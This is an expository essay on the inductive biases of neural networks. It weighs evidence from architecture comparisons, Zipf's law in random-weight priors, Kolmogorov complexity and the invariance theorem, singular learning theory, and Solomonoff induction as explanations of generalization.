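Transformers are the natural candidates for a universal learner because they now do well on text, images and speech. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the biases that suit different tasks are compatible. They replaced a transformer's activation function and its softmax (which turns attention scores into weights) with functions optimized for one task. They then froze these functions and used them in new transformers, which they trained from scratch on the same task or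 a different one.

The eight algorithmic tasks included adding four-digit numbers, copying a sequence and checking whether parentheses match. The optimized transformers learned addition and nested modular arithmetic two to three times as fast as standard transformers did. The improvements seldom carried over to other tasks, and when they did, the tasks were usually closely related, such as addition with the digits in normal and in reversed order. Many optimized transformers did worse than standard ones on tasks they had not been optimized for.

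All these tasks have short programs, except one that requires memorizing a table of numbers. If the standard transformer strongly preferred short programs in general, it would probably need less tuning for the tasks that have them. However, Teney and colleagues compared accuracies after a fixed number of training steps, so poor transfer may partly reflect slower learning. They also optimized each design for a single narrow task. They leave open whether one design could suit all eight tasks, and suggest optimizing for several at once.

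The improvements were much smaller on English text and computer code, but they transferred well between datasets. Teney and colleagues present their results as a challenge to Goldblum and colleagues' view that one architecture can be optimal for a vast set of tasks. The results fit better with the more modest claim that one architecture can be good enough for many kinds of data that people care about, without being the best for any of them.

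### Transformers and LSTMs on noisy inputs

Direct comparisons between architectures also point to different preferences. *Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers trained on Boolean functions lean more toward low sensitivity than LSTMs do. Peters and colleagues examined how this preference affects learning from noisy inputs. They computed each label from a random string of bits, flipped some of the bits before showing the string to the network, and then tested the trained network on clean strings.

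In one task, networks had to compute the majority of five relevant bits out of 20, with 2,000 training examples. Without noise, transformers and LSTMs both learned it reliably. At modest noise levels, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. When the task was to compute the parity of four relevant bits out of 20, many networks of both kinds failed once there was noise, but transformers succeeded more often.

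Transformers usually failed on randomly chosen functions of a few bits, even though their accuracy on noisy inputs was close to the best possible. This can happen, for example, when a function returns 1 only for the input 111 and the noise flips each bit with probability 1/4. If the noisy input is 111, the probability that the original was also 111 is only (3/4)³, or about 42 percent. The best guess is therefore 0 for every noisy input, which is wrong for one clean input in eight. Parity doesn't have this problem, because the parity of the noisy bits is still the best guess for the parity of the clean ones.

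Peters and colleagues found that the best predictor for noisy inputs is rarely more sensitive than the true function and often less sensitive. They attribute the transformers' failure to this combined with a bias toward low sensitivity. In the example above, any learner that minimized its error on noisy inputs would make the same mistake, so the failure alone is weak evidence about transformers. The bias matters more when the true function and a less sensitive one do almost equally well on the noisy data. LSTMs failed at these tasks too, but for other reasons.

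### Transformers and fully connected networks on parity

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with fully connected networks on a harder form of parity, in which only half of the d input bits count and the network has to learn which ones. With 8,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, both architectures learned the task for d = 16. With 80,000 examples, the fully connected network learned it for d = 22. The transformer, given the same number of steps, was only 50.1 percent accurate at d = 18, no better than guessing.

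Slow training was part of the transformer's difficulty, since it had not fit its training examples either. With ten times as many steps, it solved d = 18 perfectly. But at d = 22 it reached only 70.2 percent, even with 240,000 examples and 300,000 steps.

The number of relevant bits hardly affects program length. Specifying which eight of 16 bits count takes about 14 bits, and specifying 11 of 22 takes about 20. A preference based on program length would barely distinguish these functions, but the 22-bit function was much harder for both architectures to learn, and the two architectures began to fail at different points.

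With noisy data, however, the fully connected network tended to memorize the noise, while the transformer more often found the parity rule. Paren explains both results by a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. But the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and a different learning rate, and only the transformer used weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to reduce overfitting. These may account for part of its advantage on noisy data. Paren therefore warns against treating the results as a direct comparison of the architectures.

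### Differences between transformers

Even models with the same transformer core can have different biases. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) studies Chronos and Chronos-Bolt, two forecasting models of comparable size with similar training data. Chronos reads a series one value at a time, while Chronos-Bolt normally reads it in patches of 16.

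Yu and colleagues tested versions of Chronos-Bolt with patch sizes of 1 and 16 values on signals that combined a slow wave and a fast one. With the larger patches, the model largely missed the fast wave. The team also proved that, under certain conditions, large patches with different frequencies end up in nearly separate parts of the network's internal space. In the trained model, attention went mostly to the low-frequency patches. Yu and colleagues suggest this happens because slow movements dominate many time series. If so, the bias comes from both the model's design and its training data.

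The training objective also matters. Models trained to minimize numerical error tend to forecast an average of the possible outcomes, while models trained to choose among discrete values do this much less. Chronos, which chooses among discrete values, forecasts chaotic systems more accurately than Chronos-Bolt, though it is not the best model on many standard benchmarks. Transformers therefore do not all share one preference, at least for forecasting.

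### The case for a shared bias

Supporters of a universal bias can accept many of these differences, because a shared bias could explain why networks generalize at all even if differences between architectures explain why some generalize better than others. Paren's results are compatible with this view. Both architectures learned the 16-bit task from about an eighth of all possible inputs, so both must have favoured the parity rule over the many patternless functions that fit the same examples.

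The best evidence for a shared bias is in Mingard's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025). Mingard studied many kinds of network, including fully connected and convolutional networks, transformers and LSTMs. The experiments drew each network's weights at random, up to 100 million times, and recorded how each draw labelled 20 or 100 inputs. In almost every case, the probability of a labelling was inversely proportional to its frequency rank, except for the few most frequent labellings. Valle Pérez and colleagues had found the same pattern, Zipf's law, in their seven-input network.

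With 20 inputs there are about a million possible labelings, so Mingard's samples were large enough to cover them, and the law held almost to the last rank. With 100 inputs there are about 10^30, and no sample can reach most of them. But because all the probabilities must add up to 1, the height of the observed part of the curve hints at the shape of the rest. The observed height matches probabilities that fall as 1/rank over all the labelings. If they fell as 1/rank^1.1, the curve would start about seven times higher.

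The thesis also argues that efficient learning requires Zipf's law. Suppose that a learner's prior falls as 1/rank^α, and that the functions are ranked in the most helpful way possible, by how closely they agree with the target. Let q be the share of all possible inputs in the training set. If α is below 1 and the learner samples from the functions that fit the training data, its error on the remaining inputs cannot fall below ε as the number of inputs grows, where

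ln(1/ε − 1) = α · ln(1/((1−q)ε) − 1).

For α = 1/2 and a training set that covers half of all inputs, the lower limit ε is 29 percent. This limit disappears when α is 1 or more. But when α is above 1, a learner that allows for some errors in the training labels will underfit many targets. Only Zipf's law, with α = 1, avoids both problems.

Mingard also proves that the Solomonoff prior approaches Zipf's law, since a string of complexity K has a rank of roughly 2^K. On this account, successful networks share this property with the Solomonoff prior, and architectures without it never became popular. This would also fit the finding in *Neural Redshift* that several widely used components keep complexity low.

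The law has exceptions. The best-fitting exponent was 0.83 for perceptrons with seven Boolean inputs, and it also falls below 1 in deep tanh networks with large initial weights, which generalize worse. The proof of necessity covers Bayesian learners, not networks trained with SGD. However, Mingard found that, at a low learning rate, SGD on a fully connected network behaves as if it had a prior that follows Zipf's law. At high learning rates, the implied prior can be steeper. The chapter draws on a joint manuscript that was unpublished at the time.

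### The same curve with different rankings

A plot of probability against rank doesn't show which function has which rank. Two networks can have identical curves even if they rank the functions in opposite orders. The table gives an invented example with four functions of three bits, whose probabilities follow Zipf's law in both networks. The training data are two examples, 000 with label 0 and 111 with label 1.

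| Function | Network A, before data | Network A, after data | Network B, before data | Network B, after data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 48% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Copy the first bit | 24% | 46% | 16% | 18% |
| Majority | 16% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| Parity | 12% | 23% | 48% | 55% |

After training on the same two examples, network A most often copies the first bit and network B most often computes parity. All four functions have short programs, so the networks could look equally biased toward simplicity.

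Zipf's law can even hold for a prior that ignores what the inputs contain. Mingard considers a network whose outputs on any two inputs have the same correlation. The probability of a labeling then depends only on how many inputs get each label. If the correlation is 1/2, the prior matches the hypothetical rule from the discussion of random weights, which draws the number of 1s uniformly and then places them at random. Such a prior makes separating photographs of cats from photographs of dogs just as likely as any other division into groups of the same sizes. Mingard therefore calls Zipf's law necessary for a good prior but not sufficient.

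The same calculation suggests an explanation of Zipf's law that doesn't involve programs. A correlation of at least 1/2 between a network's outputs on different inputs is enough to produce the law even at low ranks, and all the architectures in Mingard's main comparison had correlations of about that size or more. Different architectures could therefore share the curve because each network's outputs tend to rise and fall together. Transformers and LSTMs both follow the curve, although they differ in how strongly they are biased toward insensitive functions.

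### Measuring the same functions in several architectures

A decisive test would take one set of functions and measure the probability of each under many architectures. If the priors of architectures A and B both stayed within constant factors of 2^(−K(f)), the ratio

P_A(f) / P_B(f)

would stay within a fixed range for every function, however many inputs the functions had. If the architectures had different preferences, the ratio could grow without limit for some functions, and those functions would reveal how the preferences differ.

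Mingard ran a small version of this test with a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet (a convolutional network with residual connections). Each network labelled the same 20 CIFAR-10 images under 100 million random draws of its weights. Mingard also compared two separate samples from the same architecture to measure sampling noise. The rankings of functions differed far more between architectures than between these two samples. Mingard interprets each architecture's ranking as its particular bias, which helps explain why some architectures perform better than others.

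This result is evidence against the claim that all common architectures favour the same functions, at least if that means they rank functions in the same order. The rankings may still overlap a good deal, and their differences may not grow with the number of inputs. The comparison also does not test the link with Kolmogorov complexity, because 20-bit labelings are far too short for that.

A larger test would need functions with many inputs and known short programs, such as copying, majority and parity, along with patternless functions that match them as closely as possible in balance and sensitivity. In Bhattamishra and colleagues' random samples, some LSTMs but no transformers computed parity, which is one small data point. With more inputs, most functions become too rare to count in random samples, so researchers would have to approximate their probabilities.

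Mingard found that in a simplified fully connected network with discrete weights, the probability of a function falls exponentially with the length of its shortest expression as AND terms joined by OR. Parity has the highest possible complexity by this measure. The network favours short descriptions, but only in a description language that matches its structure.

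## Can simplicity be defined without choosing a language, and does it explain generalization?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on a description language. A function with a short program in one language may need a long one in another, so the claim that networks prefer simple functions is incomplete without a specified language. The usual answer is the invariance theorem, which limits how much the choice of language can matter.

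### The cost of translation

Call a programming language universal if it can express every computation that any computer can carry out. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U, which is a U program that reads V programs and runs them. Placing this interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x, so K_U(x) exceeds K_V(x) by at most the interpreter's length. An interpreter for U written in V gives the limit in the other direction. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter, which does not depend on x.

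Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that the invariance theorem guarantees less than it seems to. For any two fixed languages, the difference in complexity per bit approaches zero as strings get longer. But for any given string, we can choose two languages that make the difference as large as we like.

Adding a constant c to K divides the prior 2^(−K) by 2^c. An interpreter of 1,000 bits is only 125 characters of program text, yet with it the prior probability of a function can differ between two languages by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301.

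### Seven inputs are too few

A Boolean function of seven inputs never needs a program much longer than 128 bits, because the program can contain the function's table of outputs. An interpreter can easily be longer than that, in which case the theorem places no useful limit on the complexity of any such function.

A translator of little more than 128 bits is enough to make a random function simple and a constant function complex. Let r be a table of 128 coin flips. Define a language V that runs each program as U would but, if the output is exactly 128 bits long, flips the bits at the positions where r has a 1. The program that prints 128 zeros in U prints r in V, so r is as simple in V as the constant function is in U. Printing 128 zeros in V requires a program that prints r in U, which takes about 128 bits. Almost all functions are complex in both languages, as the counting argument requires,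 but the few simple ones are different.

With longer strings the theorem has more force:

| Object | Length of a plain list | A 1,000-bit translator, as a share of that |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean function of 7 inputs | 128 bits | 781% |
| Labels of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 166,000 bits | 0.6% |
| Boolean function of 20 inputs | 1,048,576 bits | 0.1% |

A 1,000-bit translator cannot make a patternless function of 20 inputs simple, but it can change the ranking of functions that are already simple. Copying, majority and parity all have programs of perhaps a few hundred bits, so parity could come first in a language that has a one-character command for it. Even for large inputs, the theorem therefore doesn't settle whether networks favour the simplest functions or only some simple ones.

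*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) takes the optimistic view that after finitely many observations, the data override any difference between priors that comes from the choice of language. How many observations this takes depends on the length of the translator between the languages. For a Solomonoff predictor, switching to a language with a 1,000-bit translator adds at most about 1,000 bits to the total prediction loss. That averages a thousandth of a bit per prediction over a million predictions, but more than 15 bits over 64, whereas assigning equal probability to two labels gives a loss of only one bit per prediction. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, the choice among functions that fit all 64 training labels depends on the prior, and therefore on the language.

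Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two defenses of the Solomonoff prior do not work together, because two computable approximations of the prior need not converge. The first defense is that the prior's dependence on the language matters less with more data, since different Solomonoff priors converge. The second is that computable approximations can stand in for the prior, which no computer can calculate. Neural networks are computable, so convergence between ideal predictors does not remove the dependence on language for them.

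### Every prior is a code

Any probability distribution over functions defines a description language of its own. Give each function a codeword of length

L(f) = −log₂ P(f),

rounded up to a whole number of bits. Probable functions then have short codewords. The most frequent function of Valle Pérez and colleagues' seven-input network, with a probability of about 1.1 percent, gets a codeword of 7 bits, and a function with a probability of 2^(−128) gets one of 128 bits.

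In this code, every network prefers simple functions, because the functions it is more likely to produce have shorter descriptions. If a network computed parity in half of all random draws, parity would have a one-bit description. The architecture that Teney and colleagues built to produce white noise also has a prior, so it too has a code in which its more probable outputs are shorter. Sterkenburg makes the general point that every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length and can be seen as having some simplicity bias. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) shows how arbitrary such a measure can be, with a code in which a function's length depends only on its place in a list.

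"Networks prefer what is simple for them" is thus true by definition. The claim is informative only if the measure of simplicity is independent of the networks. Mingard and colleagues' finding meets this condition, since Lempel-Ziv complexity was not derived from any network's prior, and the relation could have failed, as it did for tanh networks with large initial weights. The finding establishes a match with one particular compression method.

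A similar problem affects the idea that networks approximate Solomonoff induction. The usual way to make Solomonoff's method computable is to limit the number and running time of the programs it considers. Sterkenburg points out that for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal language and limits under which that predictor is the only program considered, so it counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. A claim like the one in the title of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) is therefore informative only if the language and the limits are chosen independently of the model.

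Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to prefer one universal language as the most natural, because all of them are equally good under the theory. Any argument for one of them has to come from outside the theory, and will look much like an argument for a particular inductive bias. According to Musat, Ebtekar and colleagues instead measure program length relative to what is already known, so a program can use that information without it adding to the program's length. Simplicity then depends on an observer's knowledge rather than on an arbitrary choice of language, so it differs between observers who know different things.

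### A network is not a universal computer

The invariance theorem applies only to universal languages, and an ordinary network's weights are not a universal language. A network of fixed size performs a fixed number of operations on inputs of a fixed length. It can't run a program that needs more steps, so it can't interpret every program.

Only one direction of the coding theorem holds for neural networks. A universal computer can simulate a network, so by the coding argument, any function that random weights produce with high probability must have a short program. Proving the converse, that every function with a short program has high probability, would require an interpreter inside the network. Parity is a counterexample for wide, deep ReLU networks because it has a short program but low probability.

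Networks that repeat their layers and have unlimited memory are universal, meaning they can run any program. So are transformers that write out intermediate results and read them back in. For networks that repeat their layers, Musat's theorem shows that the smallest total weight needed to compute a function f is approximately K(f)/log₂ K(f), counted in the smallest steps by which weights can differ. If the shortest program for f is 10,000 bits long, that is about 750 steps. The ratio of the smallest total weight to this estimate approaches 1 only as K(f) grows without limit. Adding a constant to K(f) makes no difference in that limit, so the theorem holds for every universal language, but for the same reason it can't be used to determine which of two simple functions is simpler for a network.

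Weight decay is a standard technique that pulls weights toward zero during training. Musat concludes that, with the right strength of weight decay, the best possible solution compresses the data about as well as the most probable solution under the Solomonoff prior. But there is evidence that training may not find that solution. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw and colleagues (2026) constructed a training objective for transformers based on description length. On an algorithmic task, a simple solution that generalized well scored better than its rivals on this objective, but standard optimizers starting from random weights failed to find it.

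For networks without loops, the size of the weights corresponds to a different language. Musat describes a 2025 theorem by Jacot that relates the smallest weights a residual network needs to approximate a function to the size of the smallest binary circuit that does so. A circuit has no loops either, so it needs a separate copy of every repeated step. A program for the parity of a thousand bits is barely longer than one for ten bits, but the circuit is about a hundred times larger. The theorem gives a precise sense in which an architecture has its own language, and for ordinary networks without loops, complexity in that language corresponds to circuit size rather than program length.

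### From volumes of weights to description lengths

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, studies Bayesian learning in models where many weight settings compute the same function. Its central quantity is a volume. Suppose a model's weights can produce the true distribution q of the data. Let V(ε) be the volume of all weight settings whose predictions diverge from q by at most ε. For small ε,

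V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where C is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number that makes only a minor correction. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the required accuracy rises, so a large region of weight space computes nearly the right function.

If only one setting of d weights is correct and the divergence grows with the square of the distance from it, then the accurate settings fill a ball of radius about √ε, and λ is d/2. Redundant weights lower λ. For example, suppose a model predicts w₁·w₂·x and the true answer is always 0. The prediction is right whenever either weight is 0, so the accurate settings form a cross instead of a small disc, and λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

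Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn these volumes into a code. A sender first describes a function and then encodes the data with it. The description of the function takes

log (total volume / volume of settings that nearly compute it),

so functions that fill more of weight space are cheaper to send. Greater accuracy costs more in this first part and saves bits on the data, and the best compromise for n examples is an ε proportional to 1/n. The total length then exceeds that of an ideal code, one that uses the true distribution from the start, by

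λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1).

With a million examples, λ = 100 and m = 1, the excess is about 2,000 bits plus the unspecified constant. For a model with 10,000 weights and no redundancy, λ is 5,000 and the excess is about 100,000 bits.

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the model can represent this distribution exactly, and that no outcome has a probability below some fixed minimum. It also describes only the limit of very large n. In experiments with Pythia, a family of language models, Urdshals and colleagues found that models with a larger estimated λ tolerated less compression. When they compressed models by rounding the weights, the relation was linear over much of training. The experiment also checked the estimates themselves, because the models had up to 6.9 billion weights and nobody knows the true λ of networks that large.

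This work connects weight volume to description length, but the network itself defines the description language. Urdshals and colleagues write that their code favours hypotheses that are "simpler according to the model's own implicit bias". Every prior defines such a code, and their work adds a method for estimating its lengths in large models.

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, tries to connect the same volumes to programs. He considers a Bayesian learner that starts with all weight settings in some region equally likely and predicts one label after another. Let w* be any single setting, and let V_ε be the volume of settings whose log-probabilities match those of w* to within ε bits on every possible input. Then, for n labels,

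total loss ≤ loss of w* + nε + log₂(total volume / V_ε).

The proof takes one step. The settings near w* make up a share V_ε/(total volume) of the prior, and each gives the labels at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w* does. The learner averages over all settings, so the probability it gives the labels is at least the probability under w* multiplied by both factors. If the settings near w* fill a fraction 2^(−5,000) of the region, the learner's total log loss exceeds that of w* by at most 5,000 bits plus ε bits per label. Over 100,000 labels, that is at most 0.05 + ε bits per label.

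Unlike the result of Urdshals and colleagues, this bound holds for any number of examples and doesn't require them to come from one distribution. But it requires the neighbours of w* to agree with it on every input that could occur, which can make V_ε much smaller. The bound also isn't specific to networks, since it holds for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials.

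Linking volumes to programs requires showing that every short program corresponds to a large volume. One approach is to have some of the weights act as an interpreter and others hold the program. The number of bits needed to specify these weights is then the program's length plus a constant for the interpreter, as in the invariance theorem. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq conjectures that a computer with limited time and memory can imitate any network with constant overhead, and guesses that this is roughly true. He thinks the converse, that a network can imitate such a computer with constant overhead, is likely false for arbitrary architectures. It might hold for recurrent networks and for transformers that write out intermediate steps, but he couldn't prove it. The unused weights must not disturb the computation, whatever values they take, and his attempts to ensure this kept multiplying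 the program length by some factor.

Multiplying the program length by a factor is much worse than adding a constant. If a K-bit program took 2K bits of weight volume, a function with a 100-bit program would have a probability of about 2^(−200) instead of 2^(−100), and the gap would grow with every additional bit. The informal argument in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* simply assumes that the network can act roughly like a universal computer with limited resources.

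Even a successful proof would leave a difference between the two theories. A program has a fixed length, but in singular learning theory the number of bits needed to specify the weights grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, because more data justify greater precision. A comment on *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq's earlier sketch, argues that K is central to Solomonoff's theory only because programs, unlike real-valued weights, can be listed one by one. Weights on an actual computer have finite precision, so the number of bits must eventually stop growing, but possibly only with far more data than anyone trains on.

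### Simple classes and simple functions

Even if someone fixed a language, and networks did prefer functions with short programs in it, we would still need to explain why this preference makes them generalize. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that nobody has done so, and that the word "simplicity" makes the omission easy to miss.

Classical learning theory does link generalization to a kind of simplicity, but one that belongs to a whole class of functions. The capacity of a class measures how flexibly its functions can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite, then with enough independent examples, every function in the class probably has a training error close to its true error. No such guarantee exists if the capacity is infinite. Like the earlier guarantee for finite classes, this one holds for any data distribution, so it does not assume that the world is simple.

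The members of such a class need not be simple. A class of a thousand random labelings has the same guarantee as a class of the thousand labelings with the shortest programs. Conversely, the functions sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but the class has infinite capacity if we use the sign of the output as a label. We can choose a set of points of any size so that, however we label them, some α produces those labels.

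Networks that can memorize random labels have too much capacity for these guarantees. Newer explanations therefore propose that training picks a simple function from all those that fit the data, where "simple" may mean smooth, small in its weights or low in Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these are properties of single functions, that each depends on a choice of language or parametrization, and that no comparable theorem connects any of them to generalization. In their words, "it is the name 'simplicity' that does the work a theorem used to do." On this view, the apparent use of Occam's razor is a substantive assumption about which functions tend to be right.

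### Wilson's case and the compression bounds

Andrew Wilson, one of Goldblum's co-authors, defends the opposite view in *Deep learning is not so mysterious or different* (2025). By Sterkenburg and colleagues' account, he holds that a model can fit its data perfectly and still generalize if it can represent a wide range of functions and prefers the simpler ones among those that fit. On this view, the wide range makes it likely that a good function is available, and the preference makes it likely that training selects it. In earlier work, Wilson and Izmailov reproduced the random-label experiments with Gaussian processes, which can also fit arbitrary labels but strongly favour simple functions. So memorizing noise and generalizing well on real labels are not unique to neural networks.

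Wilson also has a theorem that seems to be just what the critics say is missing. It is the compression bound from the experiments on tables, which allows a margin of about √(K(h) ln 2 / (2n)) between training error and true error. K(h) is the complexity of the single function h that training returned, and the margin does not depend on the size of the class. The choice of language matters little when there are enough examples. In the earlier example of a 5,000-bit network with 20,000 training examples, a 1,000-bit translator would raise the margin only from 29 to 32 percentage points.

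Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds depend on a prior. The derivation works for any prior P chosen before seeing the data, with −ln P(h) in place of K(h) ln 2. A prior concentrated on a thousand random labelings gives those labelings a strong guarantee. The guarantee is therefore stronger for functions that are more probable under the chosen prior, whether or not they have short programs. It is useful only if some function that the prior favours also fits the data. Lotfi and colleagues attribute such a fit to the structure of real datasets, which is the kind of assumption the critics wanted to make explicit.

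This reply is right about what the bound assumes, but it would apply to the classical theorem too. Low capacity in a class guarantees a small gap between training error and true error, but does not ensure that any member of the class is accurate. The compression bound likewise limits the gap for any distribution of the data. In both cases, low true error also requires that the learner happen to suit the problem. When a compressed network fits its training set well, the bound explains why it also does well on new data, but not why a short description that fits existed or why training found it.

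A more serious limitation concerns networks that fit noisy data perfectly, the case that puzzled people in the first place. Suppose that one binary label in ten is wrong at random. A network that reproduces all n training labels has to encode which ones are wrong, which takes about 0.47n bits. Its K(h) is at least that large, so the margin is at least

√(0.47 × 0.69 / 2) ≈ 0.40,

however many examples there are. The bound can never guarantee an error below about 40 percent, although a good predictor would be wrong on only 10 percent of new labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point without the bound. Such a network has no training error and at least 10 percent true error, so no theorem can guarantee a gap smaller than 10 percentage points.

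They also observe that Wilson's theorem is essentially the same as the one behind a classical method that accepts some training error in return for a simpler function. A compressed network makes this trade, but an ordinary network that fits every label does not, and in that case the preference for simple functions is still an assumption that needs support. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several possible ways to support it without endorsing one. Some philosophers treat a preference for simple laws as a basic principle of induction that needs no justification. A more cautious option is to defend the assumption separately for each kind of data, which would also fit Teney and colleagues' finding that the bias does not help on every task.

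### Does Solomonoff's theory supply the missing theorem?

Wilson and Mingard's group both cite Solomonoff induction as a reason to expect that preferring short programs will work well. The theory does include a strong guarantee, but Sterkenburg argues that the guarantee has little to do with simplicity.

Take any list of predictors and give each a positive weight w_i, with the weights adding up to at most 1. A mixture that averages their predictions by weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, satisfies

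loss of the mixture ≤ loss of predictor i + log₂(1/w_i)

on every sequence and for every i. The proof is the step that Bushnaq uses for networks. The mixture gives each sequence at least w_i times the probability that predictor i gives it. If a predictor has a weight of one in a thousand, the mixture loses at most 10 bits to it, however long the sequence.

Solomonoff's method is a mixture of this kind whose list includes every computable predictor. Its guarantee comes from the breadth of the list and holds for any positive weights, even ones that don't favour short programs. Sterkenburg adds that one can write the same family of predictors in other ways that leave the link to short descriptions no longer visible.

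The weights do matter when data are scarce. If the right predictor has a weight of 2^(−1,000), the mixture may incur a thousand bits of loss before finding it. A prior that favours short programs would help greatly if the right predictor has a short program. But the theorem doesn't establish which predictors deserve the larger weights, as the simplicity assumption was supposed to do for a learner with limited data.

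No network can have the full guarantee in any case, because every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, as Sterkenburg shows following an argument by Hilary Putnam. Each bit of such a sequence is one to which the predictor, given the earlier bits, assigns a probability of at most one half, so the predictor never does better than guessing. Yet a short program can generate the sequence, since it needs only the predictor's code and a few extra lines. For a network that retrains after every bit, with 20,000 bits of training code and a fixed random seed, the program is barely longer than 20,000 bits, even if the sequence is billions of bits long.

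Sterkenburg applies this to the work of Mingard and colleagues. He finds it interesting and possibly important that a network's prior resembles the distribution of a popular compression algorithm, and that this prior suits real data. But he writes that treating the network's prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's universal prior "does not seem very useful, or even meaningful". He would instead study the bias like any other, by asking which kinds of data it is appropriate for.
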